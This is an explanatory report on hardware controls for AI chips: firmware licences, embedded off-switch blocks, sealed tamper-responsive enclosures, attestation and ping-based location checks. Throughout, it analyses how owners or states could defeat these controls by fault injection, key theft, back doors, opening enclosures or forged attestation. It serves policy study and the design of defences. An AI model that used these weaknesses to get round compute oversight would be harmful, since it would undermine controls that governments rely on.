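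AMD's practice shifted slightly in 2026. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a notice published on 11 August, describes another attack that needs physical access and could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor. AMD still called the attack outside its threat model but released updates as an extra layer of defence. It had begun distributing them in November 2025, within weeks of saying that it would not mitigate the attack on memory. Firmware may have been able to help with this attack but not the one on memory, so the notice does not show that AMD has changed its policy.

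Intel now offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in one procedure (Intel, 2026). NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the company's next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which puts 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own main processors into a single protected area. Nvidia would then no longer depend on Intel or AMD for the main processor's signing key, but it would have to protect that key itself.

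An attacker can also forge an attestation report without physical access. In 2026 researchers found that a malicious cloud provider could do this on AMD servers, and read protected memory, using software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The provider controls the software that sets up the server's internal connections at start-up. AMD's own threat model treats that software as untrusted, so AMD had promised protection against this kind of attacker.

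## Licences and off-switches proposed for AI chips

A regulator has to act on an attestation report, whereas a chip that needs an operating licence stops working without a current one, wherever it is. The security module that CNAS proposed in 2024 would keep a chip from running if its firmware or, where the rules required one, its licence was out of date. CNAS compared this to the product licences that unlock commercial software.

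The licence was aimed at owners who had obtained chips in breach of an export agreement, or who refused a check that the law required. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, suggested in an interview with Wired (Knight, 2024) that developers might be able to deploy a model only after it had scored well enough on a safety test. That would take much more than a licence, because the chip would need some way to identify the model it was running and get its test result.

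Licences have since appeared in proposals for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four include kill switches, three include licences enforced by firmware, and two include neither. Inside a building that inspectors control, a chip lock is mostly a convenience, because the inspectors can cut the power. It matters more for chips that inspectors can't find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden facilities to become impossible to detect reliably as they get smaller.

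The proposals differ on what should happen when a chip's licence expires. CNAS would block the chip completely, while a RAND scheme that Ansari describes would cut it to 1% of its performance. At 1%, a buyer would need a hundred times as many chips to make up the loss, compared with twice as many under Nvidia's mining limiter.

### A licence delivered by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the version that a manufacturer could introduce fastest. It needs no new hardware if the chip already has secure boot, protection against loading old firmware, and memory that the owner cannot alter.

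The licence is a small file that identifies one chip, has a serial number and grants a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.75 billion a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU. He chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to turn chips on or off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead, so that a licence could cap the size of a training run.

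After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its memory. It accepts one only if the licence names that chip, has a higher serial number than any the chip has used, grants a sensible allowance and bears the regulator's signature. The chip then records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. The meter falls with every clock cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

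This exchange uses serial numbers instead of a nonce to prevent reuse, so a regulator can issue licences in advance and even email them to a data centre with no outside connection. But the chip must record the numbers it has used, in memory that its owner cannot restore to an earlier state. Petrie suggests fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and thinks a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare.

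If a chip has 100 spare fuses and burns one for each licence, the licences would have to run for 18 days on average to last five years, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its licence whenever it loses power, so each restart would use up another fuse. If the memory is too small, Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send the regulator a request containing a random number each time it starts, so the design needs a nonce again.

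Petrie considered licensing simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limiter, because the firmware does not need to recognise what the chip is working on. He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and thought licensing could be added to both new and existing chips within a year. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 had the necessary features, but did not list how much spare memory it had.

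Firmware licensing would be hard to impose on chips already sold, because their owners could keep running older firmware that Nvidia signed before licensing existed, just as owners of the RTX 3060 could keep the faulty driver. The usual defence is a ratchet, a counter in the chip that only goes up and sets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. But the counter goes up only when somebody installs an update that raises it. Petrie proposes making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. This might persuade a cloud company, but it gives buyers of smuggled chips no reason to update. Firmware licensing would therefore be most effective on chips that leave the factory with it.

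Petrie also concedes that a single flawed release could be exploited indefinitely on chips last updated before the fix. Physical attacks remain possible, and he relies on them being expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. The 2025 attacks on servers used equipment costing less than $1,000, though they targeted attestation keys, not a licence meter. A start-up flaw like the one in the Nintendo Switch would defeat the scheme without any such equipment.

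An owner could also hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, before granting each new licence, the regulator could require an attestation report showing that the chip had used the previous one. The regulator could rely on that report only if the chip's attestation key were secure.

### The licence exchange in an embedded off-switch

A firmware licence depends on one check in one place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block performs a simple task that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right, and works only with recent authorisation.

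Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the controls that stop a machine when its operator lets go. The chip needs a regular "on" signal to keep working, so isolating it would eventually stop it. An "off" signal would not work, because the owner could block it by shielding the chip or disconnecting it from any network.

1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a nonce, here a random number of 128 bits, and the chip passes the nonces to its owner.
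2. The owner sends them to the authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. Each block uses a public key wired into its circuit to check that the authoriser signed the licence and that the licence matches the nonce it issued. If so, the block raises its allowance.
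5. Each operation that the block authorises lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its task until it receives a new licence.

Petrie's design reverses the dongle's challenge and response. The chip issues the challenge, and an authority that the owner does not control must answer it. The owner carries the messages and can delay or lose them, but cannot change a licence without invalidating its signature. Restarting the chip does not help either, because that resets the allowance to zero.

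### What the blocks would cost

Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built compact versions with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the total.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who disturb the circuit or measure its power use. The main design does not need protection against power measurement, because checking a signature with a public key uses no secret that the measurements could reveal. Detectors for disturbances would still take up space, but even if they tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would occupy only 1.5% of the chip. Fitting the blocks in among the other circuits is probably the harder engineering problem,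 and Petrie expects it to complicate the physical design.

The random numbers, or nonces, must be unpredictable and practically never repeat, since a repeated nonce would let the owner reuse an old licence. Petrie estimates the risk of a repeat from the number of licences the authoriser might issue over five years. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, the total is 3.65 × 10^12. The paper prints 36 × 10^12, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26 with the corrected total and 1 in 10^25 with the printed one, which is negligible in both cases.

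Owners could repeatedly request new nonces, but this would not help them much. Even if 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips produced a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match would be about one in six million. This assumes that the random number generators work properly, unlike the one in the smartcard that produced almost nothing but ones. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and giving some blocks a permanent counter instead of a random number generator.

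The exchange also adds traffic. A nonce takes 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would send out 16 kilobytes each time, close to the paper's estimate of about 10, and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. This is a trivial amount of data, but some operators who keep their data centres cut off from outside networks might object to sending out random-looking numbers in which somebody could hide other information.

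### A lock that contains no secret

Attackers who extracted a key from a dongle could build an emulator, and researchers who extracted one from a server processor could forge its reports. The chip in Petrie's main design holds no key that would allow a similar attack. Someone who read out every bit of it would find the public key, which can check a licence but cannot produce one, so publishing that key would not weaken the lock.

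An attacker can still tamper with the lock itself, for instance by changing the wired-in key or the circuit that acts on the result of the check. But each chip has to be altered separately, whereas a licence-signing secret found inside one chip would have opened every chip that trusted it.

Petrie gives up this advantage in some of the additional block designs. Large quantum computers might one day work out a private key from the public one, so Petrie suggests including blocks that use AES with a secret key known to both the block and the authoriser. Each block would have its own key, which limits the damage from extracting one. But the authoriser would have to keep a record of every key, or some means of regenerating them, and either would be a target for theft. Another design uses no cryptography. Each block stores thousands of secret bits, and a licence has to contain the ones that the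 nonce selects.

### Does redundancy favour the defender?

Petrie argues that security blocks put the burden on the attacker, who would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. Defenders of computer systems often complain of the opposite problem, that they have to succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

How much this helps depends on how reliably an attacker can defeat a single block. If the chance of doing so without damage is *p*, and each attempt is independent, the chance of defeating all *n* blocks is *p*ⁿ.

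| Chance of defeating one block cleanly | Chance of defeating 1,000 blocks | Chance of defeating 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | practically zero |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With 1,000 blocks, an attacker who fails once in 100 attempts would ruin about 23,000 chips for each one unlocked. An attacker who fails once in 1,000 would need fewer than three chips for each success. At $30,000 a chip, each unlocked chip would cost the first attacker about $700 million and the second about $80,000, excluding the cost of the work. The claim therefore holds against a careless attacker but is much weaker against a practised one. Adding blocks can restore the protection, but each tenfold improvement in the attacker's reliability cancels a tenfold increase in the number of blocks. Nobody seems to have measured the failure rate for a circuit of this kind.

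The work would also be slow. If an attacker needed ten minutes for each block, unlocking 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would take about 190 years of machine time, and ten times as long if each chip had 10,000 blocks. A large state laboratory could divide the work among many machines, so the delay alone might not deter it.

The paper states in its introduction that an attacker has to defeat every block, but in its description of the design it states that a majority is enough. With 1,000 blocks and a 60% chance of defeating each one, an attacker would almost certainly succeed if a majority were enough and almost certainly fail if all were required. Which figure is right depends on how useful a chip would be with some blocks still locked. Designers would therefore need to assign tasks to the blocks so that the whole computation fails when even a few stop.

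The table also assumes that blocks fail independently, which would not hold if they shared a flaw. A mistake in the signature-checking circuit, for example, would appear in all 10,000 copies, so an attack that defeated one block would defeat them all. That would be a class break across every chip of the design. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip. If a chip had four designs with 250 blocks each and a flaw made one design useless, an attacker with a 0.99 chance of defeating each remaining block would face 750 blocks and succeed about once in 1,900 attempts. Those odds are much better for the attacker than the odds against all 1,000 blocks, but still poor.

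Redundancy also causes problems for honest owners, because every block is a part that can fail. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in the locked position, about 1% of chips would have at least one dead block. In a cluster of thousands of chips, this would be a constant nuisance unless the chips could work with a few dead blocks. But that tolerance would also let an attacker unlock a chip without defeating every block.

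### The paper's own list of attacks

Petrie's paper mainly considers how to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. Such a project could spend up to $100,000 a chip, more than three times the price of a data-centre GPU. The paper treats resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious test. It lists eight attacks on the chip and three on the system that issues licences, along with proposed defences.

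| Attack | Main defences proposed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a logical flaw in the design | Several different block designs on each chip |
| Using a licence again | A new nonce for every licence |
| Running work only on parts of the chip that no block controls | Auditing the layout so that several blocks control every path |
| Injecting a fault into the licence check | Thousands of separate checks at random times, with detectors that reset the allowance |
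| Editing the circuit | Very small features, and security circuits placed right beside the logic they control |
| Extracting a secret | Storing only a public key, or making every stored secret unique |
| Planting a back door during design or manufacture | Auditing the design, and taking apart a sample of finished chips |
| Breaking the cryptography | Several algorithms on each chip, some of them resistant to quantum computers |
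| Destroying the authoriser's keys | Encrypted backups in several places |
| Stealing the authoriser's keys | Requiring several parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips |
| Cutting the connection to the authoriser | Licences that last for days, and emergency ways of delivering them |

Petrie's proposed defences against fault injection resemble those of the Xbox One, but Gaasedelen had to defeat only one piece of start-up code, whereas an attacker on Petrie's design would face thousands of separate checks. However, Petrie's defences have not been built, whereas Microsoft had built and tested its own.

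The proposed remedy for the back doors that most worry Ansari is to take apart a sample of chips. If every chip contained the back door, inspectors who knew what to look for would need to take apart only one. If 1% of chips contained it, inspecting 100 random chips would miss it about 37% of the time. Inspecting 300 would reduce that to about 5%, but would destroy $9 million worth of chips. The larger uncertainty is whether inspectors would recognise a few altered transistors among 80 billion.

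### Stealing the authoriser's key

With the secret removed from the chip, the most important secret is the private key the authoriser uses to sign licences. Anyone who stole it could sign valid licences for every chip that trusted it. However many security blocks a chip had, each would verify the signature and raise its allowance.

The authoriser could not easily replace a stolen signing key. Petrie wires the matching public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody can change it, which means that chips already sold would always accept licences signed with the stolen key. In the firmware design, an update could replace the public key, but an owner who was using the stolen key would not install the update. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware would also need protection. It is at least as powerful as the regulator's key, because its holder could sign a version without the licence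 check. Petrie mentions that an employee of the manufacturer could do the same.

The 2022 breach at Nvidia shows that companies holding such keys are targets themselves, and Nvidia's faulty driver shows that a key holder can sign the wrong thing by accident. Keeping the key offline would be difficult because it would be used so often. With a million chips, 1,000 blocks on each and two licences a day for each block, the authoriser would sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. A different design might let one signature cover a whole chip, but somebody would still have to use the key regularly.

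Using a separate key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key. If a million chips came in ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them. Requiring several parties to sign would make theft harder. Petrie gives the example of requiring approval from two thirds of a group of regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six of their keys, but any four who refused to sign could shut down every chip. If all nine had to sign, any one of them could shut them down.

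Much of the political objection is to that power to shut chips down. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed licences for governing AI agents, points out that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority. It therefore treats custody of the key as a basic assumption of its scheme. Ansari expects many states to reject a lock that lets a few chip-producing countries disable other countries' computers, and notes that nobody has designed a detailed arrangement for sharing that power.

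A buyer can also obtain a licence by lying to the authoriser. The signature proves that the authoriser approved the chip, but the approval may rest on false information. Petrie observes that smugglers would have to submit false applications for their chips, and he proposes surprise inspections to check that licensed chips are where their owners say they are.

### What engineers have built so far

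There seems to be no public account of an AI chip manufactured with embedded security blocks, which fits Ansari's finding that hardware off-switches lack working prototypes. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequately secure hardware in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, CNAS allowed another four years in the same report for the new chips to become widespread.

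*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, April 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents one of the closest designs, a kill switch added to two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Forzani wrote the circuit in the code used to design chips and verified that it accepted genuine commands and rejected replayed ones, but did not have a chip made. The circuit holds a secret key and takes up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. It waits for a command to switch off, an arrangement Petrie rejected because an owner can block the command. Forzani tried disguising the command as ordinary sentences for the AI model to process, but found that statistical analysis could pick them out.

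In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a working gate on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The gate controls the only route for sending jobs from the processor to a small AI accelerator on the same chip. A separate board approves each job, encrypts it and gives it a sequence number. The gate releases a job only after checking all of it, and refuses any job that is not newer than the last one it accepted.

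In a test with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass of the model, which takes 210 jobs. This is good evidence that a licence check in hardware can be fast and accurate when the attacker controls only the software.

It is much weaker evidence about an owner who holds the chip. El-Hadedy's gate shares a secret key with the board that approves the jobs, and a reset wipes both the key and the record of past jobs. The design therefore works only if untrusted people cannot reset or reconfigure the chip. El-Hadedy also excludes physical attacks, as Intel and AMD do for their servers.

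## Sealed enclosures for AI chips

El-Hadedy, Intel and AMD all exclude physical attacks, although a chip's owner is well placed to carry them out. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would address these attacks by sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler processor that watches the data going in and out. The enclosure would be either tamper-evident or tamper-responsive, and a tamper-responsive one could permanently disable the chip.

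The original concept came from the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out a first design, and the British research agency ARIA then commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne) covers the engineering. Petrie and Aarne want governments that distrust each other to be able to prove claims about their AI chips without revealing their models. For instance, a state could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation.

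### A processor that watches the chip

Petrie and Aarne call the second processor the guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, and would sign and encrypt whatever left the enclosure. Its design would be public, so that rival governments could check randomly chosen finished processors against it. Publishing the design is more realistic for a small processor than for a whole AI chip, whose maker has trade secrets to protect. With about 1/192 of the power of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the guarantee processor could also recompute samples of the AI chip's work to check that the owner had described it truthfully.

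One task for the guarantee processors could be to count the arithmetic used to produce a model. Each processor would keep a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. It would send this log with any results, and the receiving processor would copy any new or higher figures into its own log.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000. If the processors kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The log for a cluster of a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

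An owner could still try to pass off the results of one training run as ordinary data for the next. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor approve outside data, or making the owner wait before using it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a wait of three months between runs, reaching 10^27 would take more than two years.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, which a group of states could update by jointly signing new firmware. The chip's owner would have to install updates, perhaps every three months, or the chip would stop working. Dalrymple (2025) suggested in the talk *flexHEG* that the rules could be updated as often as every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an emergency.

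Without an enclosure, an owner could disconnect the guarantee processor, alter it or feed it false data. The proposal therefore depends on the enclosure.

### From copy protection to banking

The sealed enclosure has its origins in copy protection. In 1987 the IBM researchers Steve White and Liam Comerford described ABYSS, a system in which a protected processor, like the chip in some dongles, would run part of a program. Weingart, who later compared tamper protection to vaults and burglar alarms, worked on the physical protection for a small version of ABYSS.

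IBM's later secure coprocessors were used mainly in banking, where they guarded the keys that protect customers' PINs. The best known, the IBM 4758, was a plug-in card with a sealed module. A fine mesh of conductors surrounded the electronics, and the module erased its keys if anyone broke through the mesh or exposed it to abnormal temperatures or radiation. It was the first device to reach level 4, the highest, of the US government's FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic hardware. That level requires an envelope that detects and responds to intrusion from any direction, whereas level 2 requires evidence of tampering.

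In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an IBM 4758 without breaching its enclosure. They exploited a flaw in the commands that its banking software accepted, using a circuit board that cost about $1,000. The sensors had nothing to detect, because the module was carrying out permitted operations. The attack needed an insider's access to the commands, but every 4758 running that software had the same flaw. IBM later corrected the software.

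A guarantee processor would have a similar weakness if its commands or rules contained a mistake. Dalrymple is optimistic about software, because a US military research programme showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can prove programs free of exploitable bugs. But a proof covers only the properties its writers thought to specify, and Bond and Clayton's attack used a combination of commands that IBM's designers had not foreseen. Dalrymple is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attack.

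In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them. But Gekker, Steratore and colleagues point out in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that the standard was not explicitly written with attacks by states in mind, so the rating is little evidence that a device would withstand them.

The makers also publish little about how their enclosures work, because secrecy helps protect physical defences. A flexHEG enclosure could not rely on secrecy, since rival states would have to examine the design before trusting it, and what they learned would also help them attack it.

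### Sensing and response

Most of the sensing Petrie and Aarne describe is similar to the 4758's. A conductive mesh in the wall changes its electrical properties when someone cuts it, and a radio signal inside the enclosure changes when an object enters. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. With many independent sensors, an attacker cannot disable the alarm at a single point. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

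A sealed enclosure could respond to tampering by erasing the chip's keys and data or by disabling the chip permanently. It could disable the chip with a damaging voltage surge, by burning thousands of tiny fuses throughout its circuits, or by destroying part of it with heat. The fuses would have to be built into the chip from the start, while a circuit to deliver the surge could be added to an existing design. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues describes an alarm kept separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely. This partly answers Nvidia's objection to kill switches, although the guarantee processor could still block the chip if its rules allowed this.

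Another option is to derive a secret key from the physical properties of the wall. Damaging the wall would change those properties and destroy the key, with no need for a battery. But generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond.

Losing the key disables a chip only if the chip needs the key, for example to decrypt its firmware. If an employee of the manufacturer leaked the decrypted firmware, owners could use it on every chip they had opened. Even if each enclosure wall were unique, the protection would then depend on keeping the chips' shared firmware secret.

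### Proving past use and preventing future misuse

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | What the enclosure must do | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving how chips were used | Leave evidence of tampering for an inspector | To open many enclosures without leaving traces |
| Preventing future misuse | Disable the chip before anyone can remove the control | To open many enclosures with the chips still working |
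| Protecting a secret model | Erase the model and its keys | To open one enclosure in time |

Tamper-evident enclosures may be enough if inspectors can visit, because a state that wants others to believe its reports has to avoid visible tampering. It might tamper with a few chips unnoticed, but doing so with many would be risky. If a state had opened 10% of the enclosures in a data centre, an inspector who checked 50 at random would miss all of the opened ones only about once in 200 inspections, provided the seals worked. The seals may not always work, as researchers have reportedly defeated some from the Cold War.

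Preventing misuse is harder because a state that has decided to break an agreement doesn't care about leaving traces, so the chip has to stop working before the state can remove the control. As Dalrymple put it, a device under physical attack "should fail bricked". The state could assign thousands of specialists to removing the control, and once they had a reliable method, they could repeat it on every chip.

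Protecting a secret model is harder in another way, because one successful attack is enough to leak it. But the owner then wants the enclosure to work, as banks did with the 4758, and can post guards. AI companies have their own reasons to pay for this kind of protection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded rack enclosures and for AI accelerators that protect models even under physical attack. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof module for storing models eighth among priorities in AI security. An enclosure designed for this market might still let the owner open it, which would make it useless for restricting the owner.

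### Heat, connections and repairs

Keeping a powerful chip cool inside a sealed box is difficult. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, far more than a bank's coprocessor. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues includes a rough calculation for a 700-watt, 820-square-millimetre chip cooled through a copper wall two centimetres thick. The chip's side of the wall would be about 42°C hotter than the outside, so a chip in a room at 20°C would reach 62°C. At 1,200 watts over the same area, the difference would be about 73°C and the chip would reach 93°C. The B200 spreads its heat over a larger area, which helps, but the calculation leaves out the joints between the chip, the wall and the cooler, which would add to the temperature.

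The wall could instead be thin and sit between the chip and its cooler. Air could also pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, or liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second circuit at the wall. The sensors in each design must work across an AI chip's wide temperature range without raising false alarms.

False alarms matter more when the response is to destroy the chip. If each of 100,000 chips had one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, the operator would lose about 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

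The chip's connections also have to pass through the enclosure's wall, and an attacker outside could read or alter any unencrypted data on them. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt the main connections.

| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| To the chip's own memory | about 3,000 gigabytes | about 11% |
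| To neighbouring GPUs | 900 gigabytes | about 3% |
| To the rest of the computer | 128 gigabytes | about 0.5% |

Designers can avoid the largest slowdown by keeping the memory inside the enclosure. Special circuits could reduce the others, but chipmakers have not always accepted the loss of performance. Nvidia says its secure mode for groups of eight H100 or H200 chips leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. VentureBeat reports that the 2026 Vera Rubin system encrypts the connections across a whole rack. Encrypted links would make it easier to enclose each chip separately.

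Repairs can require opening the enclosure, and each opening gives the owner a chance to tamper. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Many interruptions would not require anyone to open an enclosure, but some would.

Larger enclosures will contain a broken part more often. Suppose 5% of GPUs need a repair each year. About 5% of single-GPU enclosures would need opening within a year, compared with about 97% of 72-GPU enclosures. If a 72-GPU enclosure could keep working with up to seven dead GPUs, the figure would fall to about 3%, but the owner would have to buy 10% more GPUs than needed. Spares are also harder to use in some designs, such as Google's, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and a dead chip blocks the route.

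Large enclosures are easier to design because they can follow standard server or rack dimensions instead of fitting tightly around each type of chip. But an attacker who opens one gets all the GPUs inside. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulators required it and 20% with high-level political support. For a $30,000 chip, 1% to 2% is only $300 to $600.

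### How long it would take

Protection built into new chips would spread slowly. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to add it to all leading designs. Using data from the research organisation Epoch AI, they estimate that older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Unprotected chips would therefore stay competitive for 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, or until some time between 2030 and 2034 if it started at the end of 2026. Slower growth in the supply of chips would lengthen this period, because the old ones would take longer to become insignificant.

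CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread, which adds up to 5.5 to eight years.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, because data centres built in the late 2020s might still be in use when governments needed the guarantees. They therefore favoured adding parts to existing chips, which they thought might take two to four years if the parts fitted easily. They estimated that a tamper-evident enclosure would take one to three years to develop and that a full programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. But added parts are easier to separate from the chip than built-in ones, and anyone who diverted chips before they were enclosed would have unrestricted hardware. The embedded security blocks that Petrie later proposed avoid this problem because they are part of the chip.

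### What opening an enclosure would cost a state

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. But in April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", though they added that the cost per device was hard to estimate.

That cost largely determines whether enclosures would work against a state, because the state might need to open thousands of them. The secret project in Petrie's later paper on off-switches could spend $100,000 a chip. To defeat such a project, opening an enclosure would have to cost more than $100,000 if it held one chip, or more than $7.2 million if it held 72. Failed attempts would add to the attacker's costs, but if half of all attempts destroyed the chip, the attacker would lose only one $30,000 chip for each one unlocked.

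Petrie and Aarne argue that an enclosure need not withstand every attack as long as cheating is not worthwhile, and they expect intelligence agencies, random inspections and rewards for whistleblowers to help. That argument is persuasive for a treaty whose members accept inspectors, but weaker for a state that holds smuggled chips, where the enclosure might have to work without that help.

### Prototypes and the lack of tests

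The proposal's backers had hoped to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The 2024 report described work on a proof of concept that used off-the-shelf parts, cost less than $5,000 a unit, and was not intended to meet all the security requirements. Another prototype monitors a chip's power use. Gargiulo's later experiments suggest that such a monitor could recognise ordinary AI training, but that the owner could bypass it if no enclosure protected it.

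As of 2026, there seem to be no published tests of a sealed enclosure around a current AI chip. The company TamperSec is developing such an enclosure. In a hiring notice on LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, a strong claim without public evidence. Destroying the chip has had some testing, and the BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reported mixed results on an older Nvidia GPU.

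The guarantee processor has a better starting point, since Petrie and colleagues suggest building it on OpenTitan, a security chip with a public design. An independent laboratory has tested the chip's resistance to fault injection and to attackers who measure its signals, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring data centres without relying on a trusted chip, because they doubt that rival states could agree on one. They cite a survey's conclusion that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Their equipment would go on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passed. An auditor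 could later choose some hashes and require the owner to reproduce the work behind them in a secure facility. Both sides could monitor the equipment, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

They estimate that storing a year's data for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Their method aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but does not directly prevent the work. It also requires someone to watch the building in case results leave by other routes, which makes the data centre itself the enclosure. Inspectors could use the method only at sites they knew about.

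## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate cited by Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A chip sold abroad may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export rules, often cannot tell where a chip ended up. A location check would use the chip itself to find out where it is.

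### Measuring distance with a ping

Satellite navigation is a poor way to check a chip's location. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead favoured measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, a method now usually called ping-based location verification.

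A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the round-trip time. No message can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

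Suppose the server is in Singapore, the owner says the chip is in Malaysia, and the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond through air, so a cautious regulator might allow for a partly wireless route and, at five milliseconds each way, set the limit on the chip's distance at 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

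A slow reply proves much less. A reply that took 25 milliseconds could have come from 2,500 kilometres away, or from a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. Cables rarely run straight, and every machine along the route adds a little time, so the true distance is normally well below the maximum that the reply time allows. Regulators can narrow the area by using several servers, since the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one.

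The owner can add delay but cannot remove it. Relaying the server's messages from Singapore to a chip in China, for example, only makes the round trip longer. The nonce also prevents the owner from having the chip sign answers in advance and sending them from a computer near the server.

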